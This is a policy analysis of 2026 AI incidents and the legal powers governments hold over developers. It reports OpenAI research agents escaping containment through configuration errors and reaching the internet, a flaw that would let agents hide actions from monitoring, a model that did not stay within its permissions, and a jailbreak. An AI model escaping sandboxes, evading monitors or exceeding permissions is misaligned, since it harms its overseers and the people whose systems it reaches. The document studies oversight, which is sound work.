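The August precautions at OpenAI did not prevent another escape. On September 20, about three weeks after the largest run restarted, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused other training, testing and internal use of its most capable models wherever they could use tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

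This second pause lasted 11 days, and OpenAI resumed training on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and reported them to the software's makers. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web relies on. These discoveries and fixes suggest that the pause was more than a gesture.

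Outsiders had little say in when the training pause ended. OpenAI decided for itself that its fixes were good enough, and it announced that it had resumed training only three weeks later, on October 23. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood had reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

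On September 28 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. The decision came a few days after Albanese revealed the Australian breaches, as Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* notes, citing the BBC. OpenAI may have acted on the test results alone, or it may have wanted to avoid releasing an unreliable model while governments were angry about an earlier one. Either way, it delayed income from a finished or nearly finished product, which costs more than pausing an experiment.

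OpenAI has pointed to the first training pause as proof that it will slow or stop development when it cannot make a system safe enough. The pauses show that a developer can stop its most advanced training within days and restart it without lasting harm to its business. They give less reason to expect a long pause, because the longest complete halt OpenAI announced lasted two weeks. A government worried about an escaped model might want every developer to stop for six months.

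### Government inquiries

Governments investigated the incidents mainly after the companies had dealt with them. In Australia, the October hearing was part of a wider parliamentary inquiry into AI, and the government also set up a taskforce and a rapid review. On November 10 Albanese accepted all the review's recommendations, including a legal duty to report incidents and a new AI regulator, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

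US Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face breach, Axios reported. On September 30 an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. According to Axios, that investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the breach. On November 16 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices, and the company called the suit unfair (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*).

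The Australian inquiry has so far added the most to public knowledge. At the hearing, Kwon gave his account of why OpenAI waited, and documents requested by a senator showed how slowly officials passed on the warning within the government. None of this could have helped anyone respond to the breach, since the documents came out five months after it. Inquiries may still affect the next incident, because a developer that has seen a rival's executive apologise to a foreign parliament has a reason to report sooner. However, a lawsuit like California's may make it more guarded about what it reports.

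### Who made the decisions?

Fairly junior people, or people who did not know what their colleagues knew, made the most important early decisions at OpenAI. In June, on-call staff advised letting the test continue. A different team had seen the first signs in May, and the leaders responding on July 5 did not understand their significance. After July 20, senior executives received regular reports, and the response became faster and broader. In the Australian case, security staff again seem to have decided whom to tell, even though the company had been through the Hugging Face affair only weeks before.

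This suggests that a government can't always learn what it needs just by asking a developer. If the White House had called Altman on July 10 to ask whether any OpenAI agents were loose on the internet, he might honestly have said no. The evidence was in the company's records, but nobody had yet put it together. To be useful, an agreement between a government and a developer would therefore have to allow the security staff who see the alerts to warn officials before their managers have settled on an explanation.

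Governments have the same weakness. In Australia, the warning reached an official inbox on September 10, but the officials responsible for national cybersecurity learned of it more than a week later. Even if a company reports an incident promptly, contacting the wrong office could delay the response by days.

### How much would carry over to a crisis?

Some of the difficulties would probably be worse in an AGI national security crisis. Developers would still have to notice unusual behaviour among billions of records, and victims and developers would still have to compare evidence to identify an attacker. OpenAI's agents left messages that investigators could read, and made no lasting effort to stay hidden from the company. A more capable model that tried to avoid detection might leave much less evidence.

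The companies' willingness to cooperate is harder to count on in a more serious crisis, because cooperating in 2026 required fairly little sacrifice. The model that drove the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so no customer noticed when the company switched it off. Suspending a model that hospitals and banks used every day would be much harder. The victims were also forgiving, or at least had suffered little. If an agent had cut off a city's power and people had died, fear of lawsuits might have kept OpenAI from publishing as detailed a confession as it did in August.

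A disaster, however, would get senior people's attention at once. OpenAI responded most slowly to the breach that its staff considered minor, and that Albanese later called minor too. A company would not report a blackout by writing to a public inbox. The Medicare case is therefore a poor guide to how a company would treat an obvious emergency, but a better guide to how it might treat the small, ambiguous signs that come before one.

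Developers have reported faster when the news was less embarrassing to them. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* reports that in early December OpenAI and Anthropic said they had promptly told the US government about the weaknesses in encryption they had found while testing unreleased models, and had consulted it about what to publish and when. This is the companies' own account. Reporting was also easier than in Australia, because they were bringing a valuable discovery to their own government, which they already knew how to reach, and had no break-in to admit.

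## What can civil society and other businesses do?

When a developer reports an incident late or is the only one investigating it, other organisations can partly compensate. A research group can check the developer's account, a hospital can demand safety terms before it buys a model, and a union can tell its members which warnings to believe. They cannot order a shutdown, and most of what they can do requires preparation.

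### Three roles

Cibralic and colleagues looked for actions feasible under existing laws and market conditions. They reviewed the literature, interviewed people working in business and civil society, and observed five RAND tabletop exercises. Their June 2026 report sorts the actions into three roles and separates the minimum an organisation could do from steps that need coordination with others.

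Companies can manage risk where they build and use AI. Developers, cloud companies and businesses that use AI for dangerous work could each have a separate AI risk team and a formal route for passing warnings upward. They could also write safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Smaller businesses could start by putting a named executive in charge, listing every use of AI, identifying the riskiest uses and making sure a person can override the important ones. A power company that had listed its uses of AI could tell officials within an hour whether it used a model that had escaped, which is the kind of information the players in Robot Insurgency badly wanted.

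Many businesses still need better ways to govern AI agents. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, cites a Deloitte survey of companies that already use AI. Almost a quarter were making at least moderate use of AI agents, but only one in five said they had a mature way of governing them.

The second role is to reward safety through purchasing, investment and insurance. A group of hospitals could refuse to buy a model unless its developer promised to report any serious incident within 24 hours. One hospital would have little bargaining power, but 50 buying together might have a lot. Investors could ask for the same promise before putting money in.

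Insurers could charge less to companies that keep manual controls for their AI-run machinery. There is a precedent in fire insurance. In 1894 American fire insurers backed a laboratory, now known as Underwriters Laboratories, that tested electrical goods, because faulty wiring was burning down the buildings they insured. But insurers can also refuse to cover a risk they do not understand. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

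Insurance may also fail when companies most need it. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, destructive software aimed at Ukraine that spread to companies around the world. The drugmaker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion, and its insurers refused to pay, citing policy exclusions for acts of war. Merck won in two New Jersey courts before the parties settled in 2024. Since 2023 Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has required its members' cyber policies to exclude some state-backed attacks. In a crisis like Robot Insurgency, a company might not know whether its insurer would pay until somebody established whether China or a rogue AI was responsible.

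The third role is to support social stability and public trust. Employers, unions, professional bodies, charities and community organisations could plan for changes in work, pay for retraining, prepare their towns for disruption and provide credible information. For example, before an employer introduces an AI system, it could agree with a union which workers will retrain and who will pay them while they do.

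*Beyond Regulation*, a commentary, agrees with RAND that government is too slow, but argues that RAND's report relies too heavily on voluntary corporate governance and on the businesses that use AI setting up their own risk teams. This criticism is fair for the first role, because a careful water company can keep its pumps running by hand but can't repair a flaw in a model it rents. The criticism is weaker for purchasing, because a buyer can enforce a contract in court. However, buyers can't credibly threaten to leave a supplier unless they have an alternative.

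### Exercises with business and civil society leaders

RAND also has a Business and Civil Society scenario. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven, Smith and colleagues, 2026) combines results from this scenario and another, Economic Crisis. RAND ran 26 games of the two between April 2025 and May 2026. The players came from the United States, Europe and Asia, and included business and civil society leaders, former officials and researchers.

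In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers faster than retraining programmes or unemployment systems could respond. They also warned that if companies produced more with fewer workers, the US government would lose revenue just as more people needed help, because it relies heavily on taxing people's incomes. The recommendations include monitoring the labour market in real time and approving emergency spending in advance, to start automatically when job losses pass a set level. Employers and unions could help with monitoring, because they know about redundancies before they appear in official statistics.

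The players repeatedly worried that powerful frontier developers might resist oversight and capture the political process. They wanted the government to evaluate models itself and to have playbooks for dealing with dominant AI companies, ranging from information sharing to emergency intervention. They found no easy way to handle competition with China, because adopting AI faster could worsen unrest at home, while slowing down could weaken the country's economic and geopolitical position.

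Most of these recommendations are addressed to governments, even though the scenario was about actors outside government. Because the report pools two scenarios, it doesn't show whether the charity and business leaders wanted anything different from the former officials. RAND used an internal AI tool to synthesise the notes, then reviewed the results for accuracy.

The Business and Civil Society scenario also appears in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios*, which covers 26 games held between June 2025 and February 2026. Some sessions may appear in both counts, so they may not add up to 52 separate tests.

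### Independent investigation

After the breach of Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research gave officials and the public a second opinion on OpenAI's account of what its agents had done. OpenAI held the records of its agents, so the investigators depended on it for most of the evidence, and it could have refused to share any or shared less.

The access was evidently good enough to produce criticism, including the October findings about OpenAI's internal systems, but the two groups had not verified the company's repairs. Invited investigators can only ask to see such repairs, and may not press hard if they want to be invited back, whereas an investigator with legal powers could have insisted.

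Some investigators avoid this problem by starting with the victim. In 2021 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, examined a Saudi activist's iPhone and found that spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group had entered through a previously unknown flaw. Citizen Lab told Apple, which released a fix within about a week. The researchers needed the activist's consent but not NSO's. Hugging Face could have let outside investigators examine its servers in the same way. They would have learned what the agents did there, but not what the agents had been doing inside OpenAI since May.

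Other researchers take a legal risk by testing models without an invitation. A developer may close their accounts for breaking its terms of use, or sue them. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy does not bind companies. It is also unclear how far the policy covers someone who uses prompts to make a model behave dangerously, without breaking into a computer.

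Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, suggest well-designed disclosure programmes and legal safe harbours as possible near-term improvements. In a disclosure programme, a company tells outsiders how to report flaws and promises to deal with the reports. A safe harbour protects researchers from legal action if they follow agreed rules. These measures would help outsiders find weaknesses before a crisis, but would not give anyone access to a developer's private records during one. This is part of the case for embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with continuing access.

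### Warnings from inside

An employee may know that something is wrong long before outside investigators do. In 2024 journalists reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice. That June, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to give staff an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a qualified independent organisation, and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed.

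California has since granted part of this. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting system and give monthly updates to each person who makes a report.

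The protection has gaps that would matter in a crisis. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so it might not protect an engineer who found the evidence by chance. The danger must also be very large, such as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An employee who wanted to warn Australia about the Medicare portal could hardly have claimed the danger was that large, though other whistleblower laws might have helped. Monthly updates are too slow for an incident like Robot Insurgency, where the agents spread around the world within a week.

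A national law would help staff outside California. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 to protect people who report AI security weaknesses or violations to federal authorities. Legal protection can't remove every risk of speaking out, since a researcher who wins her case may still struggle to find work in a field with only a few large employers.

Employees also warn in groups, as AI company employees did in July 2026 with a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". A company would find it awkward to punish many critics at once, and a joint letter is harder to dismiss as one person's grievance. But a public letter about the pace of development serves a different purpose from a confidential report about a particular model. An official dealing with an escaped agent needs to know which model it is and which servers it has reached, and a loyal engineer would probably not put those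 details in an open letter.

Even excellent whistleblower protection would not have reliably exposed the early signs of the Hugging Face breach, because the people at OpenAI who saw those signs in May and June did not understand them. Whistleblowers are more useful when employees understand a danger and their managers want to keep it quiet.

### Who would people believe?

In a crisis, the government might need millions of people to stop using a product, stay at home or ignore a forged message. Many would not believe officials. In a 2024 Gallup poll, 76 percent of Americans rated the honesty and ethics of nurses as high or very high, but only 8 percent said the same of members of Congress. If a nurses' union confirmed a government warning, it might therefore persuade people who would otherwise ignore the warning.

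RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* shows why this could be a security problem. In seven games between June 2025 and April 2026, China exploited Americans' grievances about AI safety and job losses, and later launched physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players concluded that China's stories succeeded because their audience already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the stories were convincing. That audience would probably distrust a rebuttal from the White House or OpenAI too.

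Players in the games also struggled to distinguish protest from foreign influence, which is a danger for civil society. A union that campaigned honestly against AI job losses might use some of the same arguments as a Chinese operation. If officials treated the union as a foreign front, they would lose a messenger they might need and confirm what the operation had said about them.

Trusted groups can also improve the instructions themselves. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, families caught the disease by washing the bodies of their dead. At first, burial teams in protective suits took bodies away with little ceremony, and some families hid their dead. The World Health Organization then worked with Christian and Muslim groups on safer burials that allowed prayer and let relatives take part. Similarly, a patients' group might point out that an order to disconnect household devices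 would endanger people who rely on ventilators.

Trust within one group does not easily carry over to other groups or subjects. The clergy scored only 30 percent in the same Gallup poll, although a minister might be highly trusted in her own congregation. People may believe a nurse about a pandemic, but they have less reason to believe her about whether an AI agent has infected the water system. Someone she trusts would need to explain it to her first, preferably before the emergency.

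### Preparing to recover

*Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) argues that the central aim of AI policy should be resilience, meaning the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. This argument is appealing partly because experts disagree so much about where AI is heading. For example, a reserve water supply helps a town whether the next failure is caused by a rogue AI agent, a criminal or a storm.

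Jackson makes a more commercial case, drawing on Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents*. Perrow argued that when many parts of a system affect one another in unexpected ways, and there is little spare time or capacity to catch an error, some accidents are inevitable whatever safety devices people add. Jackson thinks that putting fast, unpredictable AI agents into such systems will make damaging incidents normal. The benefit that matters to a business is then what remains after it has paid for those incidents.

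A company that adopts AI later but more carefully could come out ahead. Consider two hypothetical banks for which AI agents, once in use, bring in $10 million a year before losses from accidents. The first bank adopts them immediately and loses $6 million a year to accidents. The second spends two years preparing, earns nothing from AI in that time, and then loses $3 million a year. After five years, the second bank has gained $21 million in total and the first $20 million.

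| Total net gain by the end of | First bank | Second bank |
|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | $8 million | $0 |
| Year 4 | $16 million | $14 million |
| Year 5 | $20 million | $21 million |
| Year 6 | $24 million | $28 million |

The second bank overtakes the first during the fifth year. If its preparations cut accident costs no further than $5 million, it would need ten years to catch up, and its shareholders might not wait. The example also leaves out the harm one business can do to another. A bank's precautions can't prevent a careless rival's agents from disrupting the payment system both banks use. Businesses acting in their own interest will therefore build some resilience, but probably less than the country needs.

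Much of the work is local. According to RAND's *Societal Warfare Games*, state and local officials may face an attack first, without clear communication with federal agencies or a good understanding of the systems involved. Jackson also sees useful work for individuals, companies, towns and states, using as models civil defence and the preparations for terrorism after September 11, 2001.

Amateur radio operators can help when normal communications fail. After Hurricane Maria destroyed most of Puerto Rico's communications in 2017, the American Red Cross asked the national association of radio amateurs for 50 volunteers to help send survivors' information off the island. The Robot Insurgency players who feared that the agents had compromised the telephone networks wanted something similar. Volunteers with their own radios and batteries could send county officials local reports, such as which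 hospitals had lost power, although they could not carry secret cabinet communications.

Businesses can prepare by keeping copies of essential data where an attacker can't reach them. The NotPetya malware wiped nearly all the servers that controlled access to the shipping company Maersk's network. One copy of their data survived, on a server in Ghana that happened to be offline because of a power cut. Maersk said the attack cost it $250 million to $300 million, far more than deliberately keeping an offline copy would have cost.

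### Should civilians disable dangerous machines?

Players in two of the four runs of Robot Insurgency discussed how the public would react. In the first turn they wanted to avoid panic. After learning that rogue agents had spread worldwide, they also considered how people might take matters into their own hands.

Smith and colleagues report that neither group settled its disagreement over whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines, but both agreed that the government would need to communicate its decision effectively.

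The argument for involving civilians is that they are numerous and close to machines that officials might be unable to shut down. If a driverless van were attacking people, a bystander who could disable it should not have to wait for authorization from the Principals Committee.

But a bystander usually can't tell an infected machine from a healthy one. A crowd might attack a robot delivering medicine, or break a controller that was keeping sewage out of the drinking water. Smashing batteries can start fires. An attacker could also send false warnings to trick civilians into destroying healthy machines.

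A narrower rule would avoid most of this. The government could ask people to switch off and disconnect only the machines they own, and leave public infrastructure to its operators. Manufacturers could supply the instructions, and firefighters' and electricians' unions could test whether ordinary people can follow them safely. This would help with household robots and private cars, but not with a factory that the agents had already taken over, where the government would still have to choose between trained crews and military force.

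### How much can they be relied on?

Civil society groups lack the authority to make anyone act. METR can publish a finding but cannot suspend a model, and a union has no power to direct the public, though it can advise its members. These groups may also be badly informed, because developers protect commercial secrets and governments classify information. As a result, they may wrongly criticise a response because they lack information that officials have.

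Many also depend on money or favours from people with an interest in the outcome. *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?* (2024) draws on 17 interviews with experts about how the industry influences policy. In ten interviews, experts mentioned academic capture, in which a company's money, data or job offers shape what researchers study and say. In 15, they mentioned companies' influence over which subjects get attention. The interviews record opinions and don't measure how often influence changes a result, but the concern is reasonable because researchers often need a company's permission to study its best models.

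Philanthropic funding can also raise questions about independence. METR says it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Jaan Tallinn, who helped fund the Robot Insurgency research, also led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021. RAND used its own resources, including unrestricted gifts, to fund the study of economic and societal impacts. None of this shows that anybody altered a finding, but readers are entitled to know who supported the research.

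Civil society groups also disagree with one another, and some reject treating AI as a national security matter at all. The AI Now Institute, a New York research organisation, has argued that companies use talk of an arms race with China to resist regulation. Civil liberties groups fear that a security emergency would give officials an excuse for surveillance. They may refuse a secret briefing, which would limit what they could say afterwards.

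The best reply to these worries is that such groups are useful because they do not work for the government. If METR had to clear its findings with OpenAI or the White House, its investigation would add little to what they had already said. A civil liberties group that has opposed emergency powers for years would be unusually persuasive if it said a particular shutdown was necessary, because it was free to say otherwise.

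Outside groups need access to evidence as well as independence, because an independent group can still be wrong. They also need funding that does not depend on their conclusions. *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?* recommends independent funding and greater access to policymaking for civil society. A government that provides this funding has to accept that some of it will pay for criticism of its own response, possibly during the crisis.

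## Can a government compel a developer to act, or take it over?

Unlike civil society groups, a government can give a developer an order backed by law. In June 2026, the US government used such an order to make Anthropic withdraw its two newest models. But American law gives the government no general power to switch off an AI model. In a crisis, officials would have to adapt powers that Congress wrote for factories, exports, sanctions and radio stations, and some of these powers fit AI badly.

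### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic launched two versions of its most capable model in June 2026. Fable 5 was for the public, while Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a smaller group of customers. On June 12, the company received a US government letter ordering it to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter.

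Anthropic could not reliably check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The Commerce Department lifted the order after 18 days, on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026).

The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. The company said the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that no developer could release a new frontier model if the government applied the same standard to everyone. Anthropic had just lost its best product, so its account may understate the danger. Despite its objections, the company obeyed the same day.

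That is faster than OpenAI's response in July, when it took nine days to shut down all the versions of its models involved in the Hugging Face breach. But Anthropic only had to close its customers' access, which would not stop an escaped agent, because it has no customer account. The ban on foreign employees could also do harm in a crisis by locking out some of the engineers best able to explain what a model was doing.

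### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. The department can also treat sharing technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export. The law has no expiry date. Until 2026, the department used it in AI mainly to restrict sales of advanced chips, especially to China. The June order was the first known use of the law against a particular frontier model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the American law firm Greenberg Traurig.

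Export controls govern who may receive a technology, so they don't obviously allow officials to stop Americans from using an American model. The June order amounted to a shutdown only because Anthropic could not separate its customers by nationality. Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to identify which of their users are foreign nationals. If developers build similar checks, a second order might leave a model running for most Americans. It is also unsettled whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the customer receives answers but never holds the weights.

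### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the President require a company to accept a government contract and fill it before its other orders. The first Trump administration and the Biden administration both used the Act during the COVID-19 pandemic, including to prioritize vaccine contracts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the President must find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise get it without serious disruption to the civilian market.

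A priority order would help a government that needed more of something, such as computing power to analyse an attack or engineers to repair a hospital's network. It is poorly suited to making a company stop doing something. It is also unclear whether an order could make a developer change its product, as Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened in his dispute with Anthropic. Under the Act's regulations, a supplier may reject an order for something it doesn't supply, and Anthropic could have argued that it had never sold a version of Claude without its limits.

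A separate part of the Act lets the government demand records and sworn testimony. President Biden used it in October 2023 when he ordered developers of very large models to report on their training and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, but the government kept the power to demand such information. That power might have helped in early July 2026, when OpenAI's records contained evidence of escaping agents but its leaders had not connected the pieces of evidence.

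The Act also contains two less coercive powers. One lets the government set up a pool of volunteer executives whom it can call into public service in an emergency. The other lets competing companies make agreements that might otherwise break competition law. President Trump used the second for munitions makers in June 2026, after nine months of preparation, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*. AI developers could use a similar agreement to pause together, but they would have to negotiate it well before they needed it.

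Most of the Act expires on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it again. That date comes from the draft text of a stopgap funding law, Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). The version the President signed in early September also extended the government's defence production powers, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump*. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists another short extension of the funding law and the programmes tied to it, perhaps into January or March, among the most likely outcomes.

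Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times since 1950, but Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least two lapses in the last 40 years. One ran from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War, and the other covered October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies can't issue new priority contracts or add priority to existing ones, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. They can arguably still place orders under contracts that already had priority. A government that expects to need cloud capacity in an AI crisis would therefore be wise to sign a priority contract beforehand.

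The power to demand information would also lapse, because it is not among the permanent provisions listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).

A bill in the House would extend the Act to September 2031 but limit priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved it by 41 votes to none in April. This limit would probably not delay the response to an AI crisis much, because a president can declare a national emergency with a signature.

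### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 applies when the President declares an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The President can then freeze foreign-owned property and forbid Americans to do business with particular foreign people, companies or governments. Presidents have used it mainly for sanctions, beginning with Iran in 1979. The Act doesn't expire, but the President must renew each emergency every year.

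In an AI crisis, the President could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to stop American cloud companies from renting servers to foreign hackers. He would struggle to use it against an American developer whose model had gone wrong without any foreign involvement. The Act also exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 two federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked Trump's attempt to ban TikTok. A developer might argue that the exemption also covers a model's answers or published weights.

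The courts may also be unwilling to read the Act broadly. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the Act did not authorise Trump's tariffs, although it lets the President "regulate" imports. A judge who took the same approach might not read equally general words as giving a power to suspend AI models.

### Emergency communications powers

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the President close or take over radio stations after he proclaims a war, a threat of war, a public peril or another national emergency. He can do the same to wire communications only if he proclaims a war or a threat of war. President Roosevelt used it to control radio after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The section is still in force, but no president has used it to shut down part of the internet.

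It is poorly suited to AI. Even if the words "wire communication" cover the internet's cables, they may not cover a data centre, whose main business is computing. Cutting the centre's connections would stop an AI model running in it from reaching the outside world, but would also cut off any hospital or bank from the records it kept there.

Officials in Robot Insurgency did not know whether China or rogue agents were behind the attack, so they would have struggled to tell whether the requirement of a war or a threat of war was met. If China was responsible, the President could plausibly proclaim a threat of war and close infected networks, but if rogue agents were responsible, he might have no such power because there was no enemy state.

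### The limit set by Youngstown

A president who lacked a suitable law might try to act without one. In April 1952, President Truman feared that a strike would stop steel production during the Korean War, so he ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Truman had no power to do this, because neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress gave it to him.

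The usual test comes from Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which said that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against Congress's wishes. In 1952 the Defense Production Act let the president requisition property, but Truman's lawyers thought the procedure too slow for the emergency. Congress let that power expire the following year, as Taxpayers for Common Sense notes. If a president seized an AI developer today, the developer's lawyers could argue that Congress had once granted such a power and deliberately withdrawn it.

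Youngstown may protect companies less during a crisis than afterwards. The government held the mills for nearly eight weeks before the Supreme Court ruled. The agents in Robot Insurgency spread around the world in one week, so a president could seize a data centre and shut it down long before losing the case. A company would still have reasons to sue, since winning might bring compensation and discourage future seizures.

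### Suspending a model within a day

Suppose the National Security Agency tells the White House at 9 a.m. on a Monday that criminals have learned to use an American developer's model to break into hospital networks. The developer keeps the weights private. It thinks it can block the criminals without suspending the model, but officials want the model offline by Tuesday morning.

| Power | What officials could order by Tuesday | Where it falls short |
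|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Suspend access for foreign nationals | Americans, including American criminals, keep access if the developer can tell them apart |
| Defense Production Act, priority order | Put the government's computing or repair work first | The developer can still serve other customers |
| Defense Production Act, information demand | Hand over records of the attacks | The model keeps running while officials read them |
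| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Stop dealing with the criminals, if they are foreign | Very hard to extend to every customer |
| Communications Act | Close the developer's network connections | Requires a war or a threat of war, and hacking by criminals is neither |
| Seizure without a law | Take control of the developer's servers | Probably unlawful under Youngstown |

Officials would do best to call the developer first, because it can act within minutes if it agrees. Meanwhile, they could prepare an export control letter and send it at noon if the call failed. They could send a demand for information with the letter, so that the government could judge for itself whether blocking the criminals would be enough.

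The government could try to use a priority order to buy all of the developer's computing power, leaving none for anyone else. It would have to pay for the computing power, and a judge might well find that the order was a pretext for cutting off other users.

If the developer still refused, the government could ask a federal judge for a temporary order. Judges can act within a day, but they need a legal basis. In 1979 a judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, because the Atomic Energy Act restricted that kind of information. No equivalent law covers AI models in general.

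On this evidence, officials would probably get the model offline by Tuesday, even though none of their powers quite fits the situation. A company that defies a national security order risks prosecution and damage to its reputation, whereas it can obey and dispute the order's legality later. Anthropic obeyed an order in June, but four months earlier it had refused Hegseth's demand to change its terms and then challenged the resulting sanctions in court. Officials should worry more about a developer that thinks obeying would be wrong than about one that thinks the order is unlawful.

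The government's options change if the developer has published the model's weights. Commerce Department rules generally exempt technology that is already public. Officials could ask Hugging Face and similar sites to remove the model, which would slow new downloads but leave existing copies running. The government likewise dropped its case against *The Progressive* after a newspaper printed similar information. Priority orders would then be among the more useful powers, because officials could use them to get security staff and equipment to the hospitals first.

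If a foreign developer kept its weights private, the President could use his emergency economic powers to freeze its American assets and forbid American cloud companies to serve it. Such measures usually take effect slowly. When the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky's security software in June 2024, it allowed updates until the end of September so that customers could find a replacement. If the model ran on servers abroad, only the government there could order them shut down.

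The US government would have almost no control over a model that is both foreign and open-weight, such as the Chinese one that Hugging Face used to investigate its breach. It could punish Americans for misusing the model, but nobody could order the developer to recall it.

### A power designed for AI

Anthropic has asked for a law that would make such improvisation unnecessary. In its June statement, the company said the government should be able to block unsafe releases if the process is fair, transparent and based on technical facts. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested the government should also have the authority to block training, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. Congress had passed no such law by early December.

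David Sacks, the co-chair of the President's science council, called Amodei's wider plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large developers could easily absorb its fixed costs, while businesses with many small custom models could not. The objection is fair for routine duties such as audits, but weaker for an emergency power, which would cost a small company nothing unless officials used it. Congress could also limit the burden by applying the power only to the most capable models and requiring a judge's approval after a few days.

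Such a law would also improve safety, because a company that knows the government's exact concern can fix it sooner or point out that officials are worrying about the wrong model. Under the June order, Anthropic had to guess what had alarmed the government.

### The European Union

The European Union has powers specifically for AI. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, wherever they are based. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's availability, or have it withdrawn or recalled. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

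A developer with sales of €40 billion would face a maximum fine of €1.2 billion. If withdrawing the model would cost the developer €2 billion, it might prefer to pay the fine, so the power to restrict the model matters more.

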